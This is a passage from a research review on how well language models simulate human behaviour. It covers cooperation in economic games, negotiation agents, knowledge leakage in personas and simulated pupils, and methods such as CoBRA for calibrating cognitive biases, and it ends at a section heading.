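*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) examines how reasoning affects cooperation. In its public goods game, four players start with 100 points each and choose whether to contribute them to a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. A contributor gets back only 50 of their own 100 points, so each player always ends up with more by keeping them. But everyone ends up with 200 points if all contribute and only 100 if nobody does.

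GPT-4o contributed in 96 percent of trials. When the experimenters made it write out five or six steps of reasoning first, the rate dropped by about 60 percent, and with fifteen steps the rate was 33 percent. Asking the model to reconsider its first answer had a similar effect. The experimenters also compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same developers and ran each game 100 times. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player could keep 100 points or give the partner 200.

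| Models (without / with reasoning) | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Contributed to the common pot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

Reasoning reduced cooperation in all four model families, but by very different amounts. The developer mattered as much as reasoning did, since DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without reasoning, while Claude nearly always cooperated even with it. The effect on punishment was less consistent. o1 paid to punish a player who had taken points from someone else in 59 percent of trials, compared with 98 percent for GPT-4o, but some other reasoning models punished more in certain games.

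Li and Shirado see a parallel in a 2012 study, which found that people who decide quickly contribute more than those who take their time, though researchers still dispute how to interpret it. But Li and Shirado tested no people and did not ask the models to imitate any, so less cooperation does not necessarily mean less fidelity. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma that Teo cites, people cooperated 37 percent of the time. If people did the same in this version, o1 would be 21 points too low and GPT-4o, which cooperated 95 percent of the time, would be 58 points too high. GPT-4o, the ordinary model, would then be the worse simulation because it is too generous, even though it has no hyper-rationality problem.

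In repeated games, one model's behavior also affects the others. Groups of four GPT-4o players kept cooperating over ten rounds, while groups of four o1 players cooperated only about 20 percent of the time. In groups that mixed the two, GPT-4o cooperated less and less. Even a few agents that cooperate too rarely may therefore distort how the rest of a simulated society behaves.

### Solvers and samplers

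Andric (2026), in *When Reasoning Models Hurt Behavioral Simulation*, distinguishes between a solver and a sampler. A solver looks for the best strategy, while a sampler produces the range of things that people might plausibly do, including giving in late, misjudging their position and settling for a poor deal. A model can be excellent at solving but poor at sampling.

Andric tested this with five simulated officials and interest groups who negotiated over limits on financial trading or over emergency electricity cuts. On each turn, an agent could support, oppose, concede, make a counter-proposal or leave. If the parties failed to agree, an authority decided for them. In all 45 runs of GPT-5.2 with its built-in reasoning, the agents made a counter-proposal on every turn and the authority made the decision.

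In the revised version of the paper, Andric accepts that reasoning did not cause this failure. GPT-5.2 also failed to reach agreement in all 45 runs with reasoning switched off. Across four model families, 314 of 315 ordinary runs, with or without reasoning, ended without agreement. In an early version, Andric had taken the failure as evidence that reasoning can damage a simulation.

Reasoning sometimes made a simulation's failure harder to notice. In the electricity negotiations, DeepSeek's agents with reasoning made concessions in 14 of 15 runs and traded exceptions, so the transcripts looked like lively bargaining, but none of the 15 runs ended in agreement. A researcher who read a few transcripts, or measured how varied the agents' actions were, could have thought the simulation was working.

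A private notebook did change the outcome. Each agent used it to record its own concessions, the other side's concessions, the current state of the talks, its view of its opponents and the open issues. With the notebook, 141 of 180 runs ended in agreement. Just telling agents to think privately did not have this effect.

The study has no human baseline. Andric compared the outcomes with published research on real negotiations and with simple scripted players. A script that gradually concedes as the deadline approaches reached agreement in 14 of 15 runs, so agreement was possible, and a total failure to agree is implausible for people. But almost all the notebook runs ended in compromise, which Andric also considers unrealistic. Without people playing the same negotiations, nobody can say what the right rate of agreement is, or whether the notebook brought the models closer to it.

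### Which model for which task

The best choice depends mostly on whether the researcher needs an estimate about a group or the behavior of individuals, and on whether a history is available.

| Task | Model to try first | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating how a group splits on a survey question | A strong assistant, asked for percentages | Questions that divide people, and views that assistants avoid expressing |
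| Predicting someone's next choice from their earlier ones | A large base model | Whether it puts most of its probability on the permitted answers |
| Drawing varied individual answers where people disagree | A large base model | The spread of answers, and whether the average is right |
| Ranking gambles or one-off games by how popular each option will be | An assistant | Whether its probabilities are too extreme |
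| Simulating people who weigh evidence over many steps | A reasoning model, compared with the same model without reasoning | Whether it makes mistakes at the same stage as people |
| Running a live negotiation or a society of agents | An assistant, for practical reasons | How the interactions end, compared with human groups |

These are only places to start, since most of the evidence comes from older or smaller models than the best ones available now. The strongest current assistants come from companies that don't release the base versions, so outsiders can't measure what post-training did to them. Nor has anyone shown that an open base model predicts people better than the best commercial assistant does. A pilot with a few hundred human answers to the researcher's own questions would be a better guide than any of the published rankings. (Training a model further on human responses, as the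 makers of Centaur did, is another option, with mixed results on new tasks.)

### What a base model costs in convenience

A base model doesn't follow instructions. If asked to act as a 52-year-old bus driver and solve the bat-and-ball problem, it may continue with another exam question or a web forum discussion of the puzzle. The researcher has to write a document in which the person's answer would naturally come next, such as an experiment record that contains the instructions and the participant's earlier responses and stops just before the next one.

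The researcher then reads the probabilities of the permitted answers and rescales them to add up to 1. If the model gives "accept" 54 percent, "reject" 36 percent and all other text 10 percent, the predicted rate of acceptance is 0.54/0.90, or 60 percent. This works only when the permitted answers get most of the probability. Shapira and colleagues left out any model that gave the permitted answers less than 80 percent on average. Their prompts ended in the opening of a structured data record, with the decision left blank. When they used a looser ending instead, the permitted answers' share of the probability fell from about 90 percent to below 10.

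Longer interactions are even harder for base models. Andric notes that base models rarely keep to the output format a simulated negotiation needs, so one badly formed turn can disrupt the rest of it. These models are better suited to predicting the next decision in a session people have already played than to simulating a whole session.

Base models also need more equipment. The researcher usually has to run the model directly, because many commercial services offer only assistants and some don't provide probabilities. At the precision Binz and colleagues used, two bytes per parameter, the 72 billion parameters of Qwen2.5-72B fill about 144 gigabytes of memory. That is more than one ordinary graphics card can hold. Newer base models of that size may not exist, since Binz and colleagues found none for the latest Qwen generations.

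## Simulating a person who knows less than the model

Any model a researcher chooses will have learned facts that the simulated person doesn't know. That is a problem because people make many errors only when they don't know the right answer. Someone who can recall that aluminum melts at 660 degrees Celsius has no reason to guess 400. Likewise, anchors had no effect on gpt-oss-120B when it could recall the relevant fact. To reproduce such errors, a simulation has to keep the right answer from affecting the reply.

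A researcher can delete an answer that appears in the prompt, for example in a reading passage, but usually can't remove one the model learned in training. The researcher then has to tell the model to answer as someone who doesn't know it. If facts the described person could not know still shape the simulated answer, this is called knowledge leakage.

### The curse of knowledge in people

People also find it hard to imagine not knowing what they know. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, called this the curse of knowledge and measured it with company earnings. They had 51 business students read reports on eight companies and predict each company's earnings for 1980. Other students read the same reports with the actual earnings filled in, and had to guess the first group's average prediction. The actual earnings were no help with this, but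 they still pulled the guesses towards them. The size of the pull is *w* in

guess = *w* × (actual earnings) + (1 − *w*) × (first group's prediction).

Suppose the first group predicted $2 a share and the company earned $3. A guess of $2.40 gives a *w* of 0.4. The value would be 0 for someone who ignored the actual figure and 1 for someone who assumed everybody knew it. The students generally fell in between. Neither paying them for accuracy nor showing them the right answer after each guess removed the bias. Trading in an experimental market cut it by about half.

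Loewenstein, Moore and Weber (2006), in *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others*, showed students two alternating pictures that differed in one detail. Only 20 percent of those who had not been told the difference spotted it. Before learning the difference, students guessed on average that 30 percent of their uninformed classmates would spot it. When the experimenters told them what it was, they guessed 58 percent. In another round, 29 percent of the students gave up 50 cents to learn the difference, and none of them then predicted well enough to earn anything.

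Loewenstein and colleagues note that knowing the answer to a trivia question often helps people predict who will get it right, because a surprising answer is a sign that few will know it. But knowing the answer makes predictions worse for puzzles that need an insight, since the solution looks obvious once someone has seen it. The bat-and-ball problem is probably one of these puzzles.

Knowing a fact can distort a prediction about another person even when the fact reveals nothing about that person's beliefs. Ghrear, Birch and Bernstein (2016), in *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief*, describe an experiment in which adults read that Vicki left her violin in a blue container and that someone moved it while she was away. Vicki should look in the blue container wherever the violin went. But adults who knew where it went thought she was less likely to do so than adults who knew only that it had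 moved. Ghrear and colleagues add that this curse of knowledge persists when experimenters warn people about it.

The nearest equivalent for language models is a test of whether they can tell which exam questions students find hard. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave over 20 models questions from four exams, along with the correct answers, and compared the models' difficulty estimates with students' results. The rank correlation averaged only 0.28. Greater ability did not reliably help, since GPT-5 scored 0.34 and the older GPT-4.1 scored 0.44. The more advanced models tended to underestimate how hard students found the questions.

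Telling the models to take the view of a weak, average or strong student had inconsistent effects, though averaging the estimates from all the prompts raised the correlation to 0.35. Supplying the correct answers may have made the questions look easier, as it does for people, but that can't be the whole explanation. When the models took the exams without the answers, their mistakes matched the students' difficulties even less well than their estimates did.

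### Telling a model to forget

Forecasting allows a direct comparison between a model told to be ignorant and one that really is. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from forecasting tournaments and told them to use only what anyone could have known before January 2023. Some of the events happened before any of the models finished training, and the others happened after all of them had finished. If the instruction worked, the models should have forecast both groups of events equally well.

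The team used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. The instruction closed 48 percent of the gap between the two kinds of question. It closed 91 percent for business questions but only 33 percent for politics, perhaps because the training text covered elections heavily.

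The later events might have been harder to predict. To check, the team used questions about the last quarter of 2024, which fell before the end of DeepSeek-V3.2's training data but after the end of GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, even though GPT-5.1 did slightly better on events that neither model could have known about. This suggests DeepSeek was using what it had learned about these events in training.

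Reading the models' reasoning would not have revealed this. When asked to reason in writing, the reasoning models avoided referring to later events 98.8 percent of the time, slightly more often than the other models, but their gap was larger (0.097 compared with 0.067).

Deleting information from the prompt works much better. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) tested characters in short scenes. In one, a character who speaks no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish where they have hidden a mirror. The prompt contained the mechanics' words and a record of the languages the character knew. Each scene had a second version with a different hidden object and place. To correct for lucky guesses, Zhang took the share of replies that used the scene's own secret and subtracted the share that used the other version's.

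Across 11 open models, the characters used speech they could not understand at a rate 67 percentage points above guessing, and speech they could not hear at a rate 72 points above it. Most models answered correctly when Zhang asked what the character could perceive. Five of six commercial models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, stayed at or below 9 points in the main tests. But their low scores could depend on the prompt's format. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 21 points when Zhang changed the layout and wording of another set of scenes.

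Zhang then replaced each hidden event with only what the character could still observe, such as the fact that someone was speaking Japanese. This cut the open models' average leakage from 61 points to zero, and the characters could still talk about everything they were supposed to know. A second model could screen replies for leaks, much as the supervisor picks among a base model's draft replies in Kang, Wright and colleagues' *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026). Neither method removes what the model learned in training.

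### Comparing a real item with an invented twin

Leakage is hard to detect in a rating because there is no correct rating to compare it with. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by pairing each real item with an invented name that looks similar. For example, psyllium husk, a fibre supplement, is paired with "Psyllyer humb". The same persona rates both from 1 to 7. If the persona's answers reflect no knowledge of either, the two ratings should be about the same.

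The team used 178 obscure real items from six areas, including supplements, household chemicals and brands. Reference sources recorded something favourable about 88 items and something unfavourable about the other 90. The team generated 1,158 possible twins and discarded 697 because at least one tested model claimed to recognise them. Five commercial models, all versions of GPT-5.6 or Gemini 3.5 Flash, then played people who knew little about the area. In the main condition, the prompt added that the person had never heard of the item.

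The team asked the persona whether it knew each of 24 real items, putting 96 questions to each of two endpoints (the services through which companies offer particular models). The answer was always no. But in the ratings, favourable real items scored 0.32 points higher than their twins (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 0.41). The difference was positive for all five models, and 72 of the 88 items outscored their twins. Asking a persona what it knows is therefore not enough to rule out leakage.

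The difference is small compared with the gap of at least 2.8 points between favourable and unfavourable items when the models played experts who were free to use their knowledge. The instruction may have suppressed most of the knowledge, but a 0.3-point difference could still decide which of two similar products wins a simulated market test.

### Separating familiarity from content

A real item might outscore its twin because the name seems familiar, or because the model knows something good about it. Lee and colleagues separate these using the unfavourable items. Familiarity should raise the rating of any real item, while the content of what the model knows should raise the favourable ones and lower the unfavourable ones. If *F* is the effect of familiarity and *S* the effect of content, then

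favourable difference = *F* + *S*

unfavourable difference = *F* − *S*.

*F* is therefore half the sum of the two differences, and *S* is half the favourable difference minus the unfavourable one. For household chemicals, favourable items scored 0.285 points above their twins and unfavourable items 0.565 points below theirs. This gives

*F* = (0.285 − 0.565)/2 = −0.140

*S* = (0.285 + 0.565)/2 = 0.425.

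Content appears to matter more here, which makes sense because the question was how safe the product was to use at home. For brands, the question was how likely the person was to buy from the company, and the result was very different.

| Area | Favourable items minus twins | Unfavourable items minus twins | Familiarity (*F*) | Content (*S*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chemicals | +0.285 | −0.565 | −0.140 | +0.425 |
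| Food additives | +0.505 | −0.153 | +0.176 | +0.329 |
| Brands | +0.505 | +0.631 | +0.568 | −0.063 |

The personas preferred a real company with a bad record to one that did not exist. Across all six areas, the unfavourable difference averaged 0.077, too small to distinguish from zero. A researcher who looked only at that average would have concluded that nothing unfavourable leaked. Lee and colleagues noticed the pattern after seeing the results. The areas also differed in their items as well as their questions, so the wording of the question may not be the cause.

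The split also assumes that familiarity affects both kinds of item equally, that bad facts lower ratings by as much as good facts raise them, and that the two effects simply add up. The negative *F* for household chemicals is a reason to doubt these assumptions, because it implies that familiarity makes a product seem *less* safe. Bad facts may instead weigh more than good ones. If familiarity added 0.1 points, good facts added 0.185 and bad facts took away 0.665, both differences would be unchanged.

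A bigger gap is that Lee and colleagues had no ratings from real people who had never heard of the items. Such people might also prefer psyllium husk to Psyllyer humb, because "husk" is a real word that suggests a plant. The team tried to match the names, but the real and invented ones still differed more in token count than planned. The invented names also carried hints of their own, since the models, without a persona, rated the invented twins of favourable items 0.79 points higher than those of unfavourable items.

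The 0.32-point difference shows that telling a persona it has never heard of an item does not make a real item and its twin interchangeable. It doesn't show how far the ratings are from human ratings, or in which direction. A researcher could add invented twins to a questionnaire and give the same pairs to people who don't know the real items. The simulation should produce the same difference as those people do, whether or not that difference is zero.

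### Simulated fifth-graders

In a reading test, everything the pupil needs is on the page, so a wrong answer usually reflects limited skill more than missing facts. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, collected 71,789 answers from 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6, covering 156 texts and 750 questions. They compared the simulated pupils with half of the classes and used the other half to measure how closely one group of real pupils matches another.

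Six models were told to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old in Norway and that the pupil might not always be right. The real pupils averaged 0.687 correct. The models averaged between 0.956 and 0.985, and the highest score came from Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of the most capable. Writing the instructions in Norwegian made almost no difference to the two models tested that way.

Balog and Bakken's remedy is to limit what the model can remember. The model first reads the text and writes down a few facts from it. The program then removes the text, and the model answers from those facts alone. In one version, the model reads once and keeps four facts for all the questions. In the other, it sees each question first and picks two facts for it. The limits come from research on working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once, not from the pupils' scores.

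The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B. The difference in spread is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two groups' scores have identical distributions. The last column is the correlation between how hard each question was for the real pupils and for the simulated ones.

| Who answered | Difference in average score | Difference in spread of scores | Correlation of question difficulty |
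|---|---|---|---|
| The other half of the real pupils | 0.026 | 0.006 | 0.895 |
| Random guessing | 0.309 | 0.518 | 0.409 |
| Model told to be a fifth-grader | 0.279 | 0.679 | 0.241 |
| Model told to be a below-average reader | 0.277 | 0.661 | 0.220 |
| Fifth-grader answers with random errors added | 0.001 | 0.102 | 0.216 |
| Memory of four facts from the text | 0.037 | 0.093 | 0.301 |
| Memory of two facts for each question | 0.238 | 0.475 | 0.455 |

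The four-fact memory brought the average and spread of the scores much closer to the pupils'. It also did so for the other five models, though less well for the stronger ones. GPT-5.4's average was still off by 0.129. Asking a model to simulate a weaker reader was unreliable. Llama did not follow a prompt to get about 65 to 70 percent of answers correct, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did and came within 0.073 of the pupils' average.

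It is less clear that the remedy makes the model read as a child does. Adding random errors until the average was right gave nearly as good a spread of scores. The four-fact memory was better at getting the hard questions wrong than the random errors were, but its correlation of 0.301 is below the 0.409 for random guessing. Guessing does fairly well on this measure because questions with several boxes to tick are harder to guess than true-or-false questions, and were also the hardest for the pupils. Even the two-fact version, at 0.455, is far below the 0.895 for real pupils.

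Balog and Bakken claim only that restricting the amount of information helps. Their model still picks sensible facts, records them accurately and reasons about them like an adult, whereas a child may remember an irrelevant detail or misunderstand the text. In another test, the model wrote down twelve facts and the program kept four at random, which worked about as well as letting the model choose.

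### Competence leakage in conversation

A teacher who practises on a simulated pupil needs the pupil to keep making the same mistake under questioning. Competence leakage occurs when a simulated learner shows knowledge or problem-solving skill that its assigned profile rules out. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) studied it in 3,339 pupil replies from 130 conversations between human teachers and simulated pupils.

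One of the pupils, Raphael, always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one in each column. For 325 − 74 he gets 5 − 4 = 1, then 7 − 2 = 5, and brings down the 3, which makes 351 instead of 251. If a teacher takes 30 apples from 325, Raphael should therefore say that 315 are left. A simulated Raphael gave the correct answer, 295, which does not fit the profile. Xu and colleagues call this knowledge leakage, using the term more narrowly than Lee and colleagues do. They use "metacognition leakage" for cases where the pupil recognises a mistake that it should not be able to see, or learns something when the profile says it must not.

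| Task | Replies that broke the profile | Knowledge leakage | Metacognition leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding, grade 1 | 181 | 36.5% | 7.7% |
| Subtraction, grade 3 | 251 | 66.9% | 12.4% |
| Identifying a substance, grade 5 | 56 | 55.4% | 10.7% |

In some of the other violations, pupils failed at things they should have been able to do. The table can't show how often simulated pupils go wrong in general, because the team selected conversations that contained at least one known violation.

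Xu and colleagues tested whether the same mistakes would recur. They took cases of excess competence from the subtraction and science tasks and put the teacher's question to five model configurations: GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.3-chat, and GPT-5.5 with reasoning off or set high. They ran each case three times in each of four formats: the question alone, the question with the earlier conversation in the system prompt (the model's background instructions), the question after the conversation was replayed turn by turn, and the question after a new conversation in which the tested model wrote the pupil's lines. These are the results for GPT-5.3-chat, which had made the original mistakes.

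| How the model got the question | Violations, subtraction | Violations, science |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 61.7% | 21.6% |
| Earlier conversation in the system prompt | 90.0% | 47.1% |
| Earlier conversation replayed | 88.3% | 37.3% |
| New conversation | 70.0% | 33.3% |

Most of the other configurations also did better when they saw the question alone, so a simulated pupil that passes a written quiz may still fail in a lesson. But the selection of cases probably exaggerates the difference. The team chose moments when GPT-5.3-chat had already failed in conversation, and replaying that conversation recreates the conditions of the failure. The new conversations partly avoid this problem, and their violation rates were closer to those for the question alone.

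More capable models generally broke the profile less often, but in the reading test the most capable model was the furthest from real pupils. Raphael's profile spells out the faulty method, so a model that follows instructions well can carry it out, whereas the reading test's "Act like a fifth-grader" doesn't specify which mistakes to make. High reasoning effort slightly reduced GPT-5.5's violations when it saw the question alone but increased them in the conversations.

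Four language models judged the replies, and one of them, GPT-5.5, was also being tested. People decided the cases where fewer than three judges agreed. People also checked about 200 of the other cases and agreed with the judges 81 percent of the time, so small differences between models may not mean much. The study also measures whether a model follows a written profile without comparing it to real pupils, and a real Raphael might occasionally get 295 too.

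### Missing facts, limited skill and biased judgment

None of these experiments tested whether a model can reproduce a cognitive bias at the human rate. They concern people who lack a fact or a skill, but someone who makes a biased judgment may have both. For example, many people who answer 10 cents to the bat-and-ball question could find the mistake by adding the two prices.

| What limits the person | Example | What the simulation has to do | How well it has worked |
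|---|---|---|---|
| A missing fact | Has never heard of psyllium husk | Answer without using the fact | Deleting it from the prompt works; telling the model to ignore it often doesn't |
| Limited skill | Cannot combine facts from different parts of a text | Use a weaker method | A small memory corrects the average better than it corrects which questions go wrong |
| Biased judgment | Could check the answer but says 10 cents | Use the shortcut as often as people do | Not tested in these experiments |

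A remedy for one limit may not help with another. The bat-and-ball question contains only two facts, the total price and the difference in price, so a model with a four-fact memory would keep both and could still give the correct answer, 5 cents. Telling a persona it has never seen the puzzle would not help either, because a model that can do the algebra doesn't need to remember the solution. A longer description of the person is also unlikely to be enough, because personal details improved predictions only slightly in Psych-201.

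Anchoring combines two limits. The person doesn't know the exact answer and lets an irrelevant number influence their estimate. Removing the answer from a simulation makes anchoring possible, but the model could still ignore the anchor, or just repeat it, as gpt-oss-120B did with invented quantities.

One way to tell these limits apart is to offer help and see what changes. Someone who lacks a fact should do better after hearing it, while someone who lacks a skill may need to learn the method first. But many of Meyer and Frederick's participants kept their answer of 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem even after hearing that it was wrong. A simulated person who first answers 10 cents but always corrects it at the first hint doesn't behave like those participants.

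## Correcting an unfaithful simulation

When simulated people turn out to be too rational, too alike or too well informed, researchers can try to correct them. Corrections range from changing a sentence of the prompt to collecting new answers from hundreds of people. It makes sense to start with the simplest, but researchers need to compare even a 
simple correction's results with human answers before relying on it.

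### Ask for a forecast instead of a performance

A model can forecast how often people will say the ball costs 10 cents without making that mistake itself, so having read about biases is most likely to help with forecasting.

The wording of the request affects the estimate. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) describes two ways to estimate a group's answers with persona prompts. The researcher can ask each persona to pick one option and count the picks, or ask each for a percentage for every option and average the percentages. Suppose the model gives each of 100 personas a 60 percent chance of taking a sure payment. The stated percentages average 60, but if every persona picks its more likely option, all 100 take the payment.

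*Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) found this kind of clustering when it ran each persona as an independent agent. The answers gathered on the model's default instead of spreading out as a population's would, and the severity varied by scenario. The paper corrects this by estimating the whole distribution first and then assigning answers to individual characters. In the example, 60 of the 100 characters would take the payment. This sets the totals, but the researcher still needs a basis for choosing which 60.

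Direct comparisons of forecasting and role-play have given mixed results. In the experiments with 9,831 gambles, asking the model to predict one person's choice worked no better than asking it to play that person, but asking for percentages reduced the error. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) compared a role-play prompt with one that asked for a respondent's most likely answer in an international survey. Accuracy differed between the prompts, but the main patterns were the same with both. Adding detail to the profiles helped less and less, and larger models made better use of it. Asking for the *most likely* answer also leaves out minority answers, so it is a poor way to forecast how answers will be divided.

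The best-known evidence on forecasting, the test with 70 American survey experiments, is indirect. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate participants rather than asking it how large each effect would be. According to *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025), GPT-4 simulated individuals with specific demographic profiles, and the team compared the simulated answers between conditions. The resulting effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, at least matching human forecasters. The published version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants, and many of the studies appeared after GPT-4's training data ended.

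So averaged role-play can predict which treatments work better, even on studies the model cannot have read. It is worse at predicting how much better, because the simulated effects were too large, as Hullman and colleagues note. They also put the equivalent correlation in the 156 psychology and management experiments at only about 0.5.

Forecasting fails when the literature is wrong about the population. Experts predicted that 30 percent of Americans would accept a bet that 60 percent accepted, and a model trained on the same papers may repeat their mistake. Forecasts also can't replace simulated people in a lesson or a negotiation, where someone has to reply.

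Old records are a weak test of a forecast. *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (2026) sets three conditions for a direct test: an experimenter or system chooses the action, a real person responds, and someone compares the response with the model's prediction. Without the first condition, a model may learn from past negotiations that concessions come before agreement, when people may have conceded because they already expected to agree. The pattern therefore doesn't show that conceding would help in a different negotiation.

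### Tell the model to be biased

If the researcher does need simulated individuals, the obvious next step is to tell them to make mistakes. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) tested this with 1,648 people, who each had a simple or a mentally demanding conversation with a chatbot and then made a choice. Three of the six choices tested framing, and three tested status quo bias, the tendency to keep an existing arrangement.

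GPT-4.1 received the participants' demographic details and conversations and faced the same choices. One prompt described it only as a participant in a research study. Another instructed it to be highly susceptible to framing, status quo bias and anchoring, and not to overthink.

Pilli and Nallur measured the biases with Cohen's *h*, which compares the shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ who choose an option under two versions of a question:

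*h* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂.

It is 0 when the shares are equal and about 3.14 when everybody switches. In these framing results, the first figure is for after a simple conversation and the second is for after a demanding one.

| What changed in the wording | People | GPT-4.1, minimal prompt | GPT-4.1, told to be biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes of a risky choice | 0.21 / 0.73 | 1.77 / 2.45 | 0.69 / 0.81 |
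| Distance to a restaurant, in miles or minutes | 0.29 / 0.14 | 0.65 / 0.24 | 1.17 / 0.93 |
| Whether a travel choice mentions sustainability | 0.23 / 0.57 | 2.22 / 1.98 | 0.35 / 0.74 |

With the minimal prompt, GPT-4.1 hugely exaggerated two of the three effects. Telling it to be biased reduced them, and the average distance from the human figure fell from 1.19 to 0.42. But the instruction also produced a clear restaurant effect, which was not significant in people.

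Pilli and Nallur judge the instruction less favourably because they count whether a bias is present, not how large it is. Across all six choices and both kinds of conversation, the minimal prompt matched the human result in 9 of 12 cases and the biased prompt in 7. But half of those cases concern status quo bias, and the human figures for it are inconsistent.

*Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) reports the status quo choices in more detail. In one, people chose between a moderate-risk and a high-risk investment, and some already held one of the two. After a simple conversation, the reported *h* was 0.08 for people, 0.15 for GPT-4.1 with the minimal prompt and 2.77 for GPT-4.1 told to be biased. The instruction seems to have produced an extreme form of a bias that people didn't show here.

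But according to the paper's table of choices, 74 percent of people chose the moderate-risk investment when they already held it, and only 22 percent did when they held the high-risk one. Those shares give an *h* of 1.09. The reported 0.08 is close to the result of comparing the 74 percent who kept the moderate-risk investment with the 78 percent who kept the high-risk one. If anything, those two similar rates suggest a strong status quo bias rather than none. The human figures for the other two status quo choices fit the same mistaken comparison.

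Either the table or the effect sizes must be wrong, and the model's figures may have the same problem. The instruction clearly changed what GPT-4.1 chose, but no one can tell whether its choices became more or less like people's until someone recalculates the effects from the raw data.

Neither prompt made the model rely much on what each participant said. When Pilli and Nallur replaced the participants' side of the conversation with random text, GPT-4.1 predicted the participants' choices almost as well as before.

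### Set the bias with a dial

Telling a model to be "highly susceptible" to a bias doesn't specify how strong the bias should be. In *CoBRA*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2025) try to provide a scale with software that repeatedly measures how biased a simulated person is and adjusts the model until the measurement reaches a level the researcher has chosen.

They first tested ordinary descriptions. A persona called John Lin was a pharmacy shopkeeper in one version and an economics professor in another. Earlier research suggests that economists are less prone to framing effects, but only one of four models showed this difference, and with DeepSeek-V3 the economist was *more* prone to them.

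CoBRA's measurements come from eight classic experiments, two each for deference to authority, following the crowd, confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) and framing. Every question has five answers, scored from 4 for the most biased to 0 for the least. If a model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05, its score is

4 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.05 + 0 × 0.05 = 2.95.

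The average over many versions of the question is the Cognitive Bias Index.

The software can change the index in three ways. It can put a number in the prompt, such as authority bias at 35 percent. It can also change the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. For this, CoBRA compares the activations when the prompt asks for the bias, says nothing about it, or asks for its absence, and extracts the main direction of difference, *v*. While the model answers, the software replaces each activation *h* with

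*h*′ = *h* + λ*v*,

and a higher λ should produce more bias. (A variant scales the push by how strongly the current text already activates that direction.) Finally, CoBRA can fine-tune one copy of the model on biased answers and another on unbiased ones, then add a multiple of the difference between the two copies to the original.

| Method | Rank correlation between setting and measured bias | Average jump between neighbouring settings | Range of the index (maximum 4) |
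|---|---|---|---|
| Number in the prompt | 0.86 | 0.18 | 2.57 |
| Fixed push on activations | 0.94 | 0.09 | 2.10 |
| Scaled push on activations | 0.89 | 0.07 | 1.84 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.91 | 0.10 | 1.86 |

These are averages over four small open models. Prompting produces the widest range of bias, but the bias changes abruptly, so a researcher who wants a moderate bias may overshoot it. Changing the activations adjusts the bias more smoothly but requires access to the model's internals, which rules out the leading commercial models.

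Control was least reliable on the Wason selection task, where a person must decide which cards to turn over to test a rule. The four methods' rank correlations on this task ranged from 0.43 to 0.75. It is the closest of the eight to the bat-and-ball problem because it is a logic puzzle with a correct answer.

Liu, Shang and Jin tested whether a bias set in one situation carries over to another. They calibrated ten personas on a question about buying insurance and then gave them a version of the problem about lives saved or lost. Settings that produced a stronger framing effect in one task also did so in the other, with rank correlations above 0.96. Both tasks are famous, however, so the result does not show that the settings would carry over to invented material like that used to detect whether a model recognizes an experiment.

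A demonstration on social media posts is a little more convincing because the task was open-ended. Simulated users read up to 15 gloomy posts and then wrote their own. Users with a higher setting for following the crowd wrote gloomier posts, while users described as having "no", "little", "some" or "much" of the bias were hard to tell apart. But the demonstration had no human group for comparison.

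The main limit of the method is its lack of human data. CoBRA can set an index to 2.6, but it doesn't show whether people score 2.6. Published effects don't show this either, because they were measured differently. CoBRA's example of framing describes the same outcome in two ways, side by side. One program "will save 200 people" out of 600, and the other "will result in 400 people dying". In the original experiment, each participant saw only one of the descriptions and chose between a sure outcome and a gamble. To find the right setting, a researcher would have to give people CoBRA's own questions and then check the calibrated model against people on a different task.

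A single setting also makes everybody equally biased. The ten personas responded to the dial almost identically, which makes them easier to control but unlike a real population. Giving personas different settings would help if the researcher knows how the bias varies among people. Because a dial makes it easy to produce the result a researcher hoped for, Liu, Shang and Jin recommend registering the settings in advance.

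### Train the model on human responses

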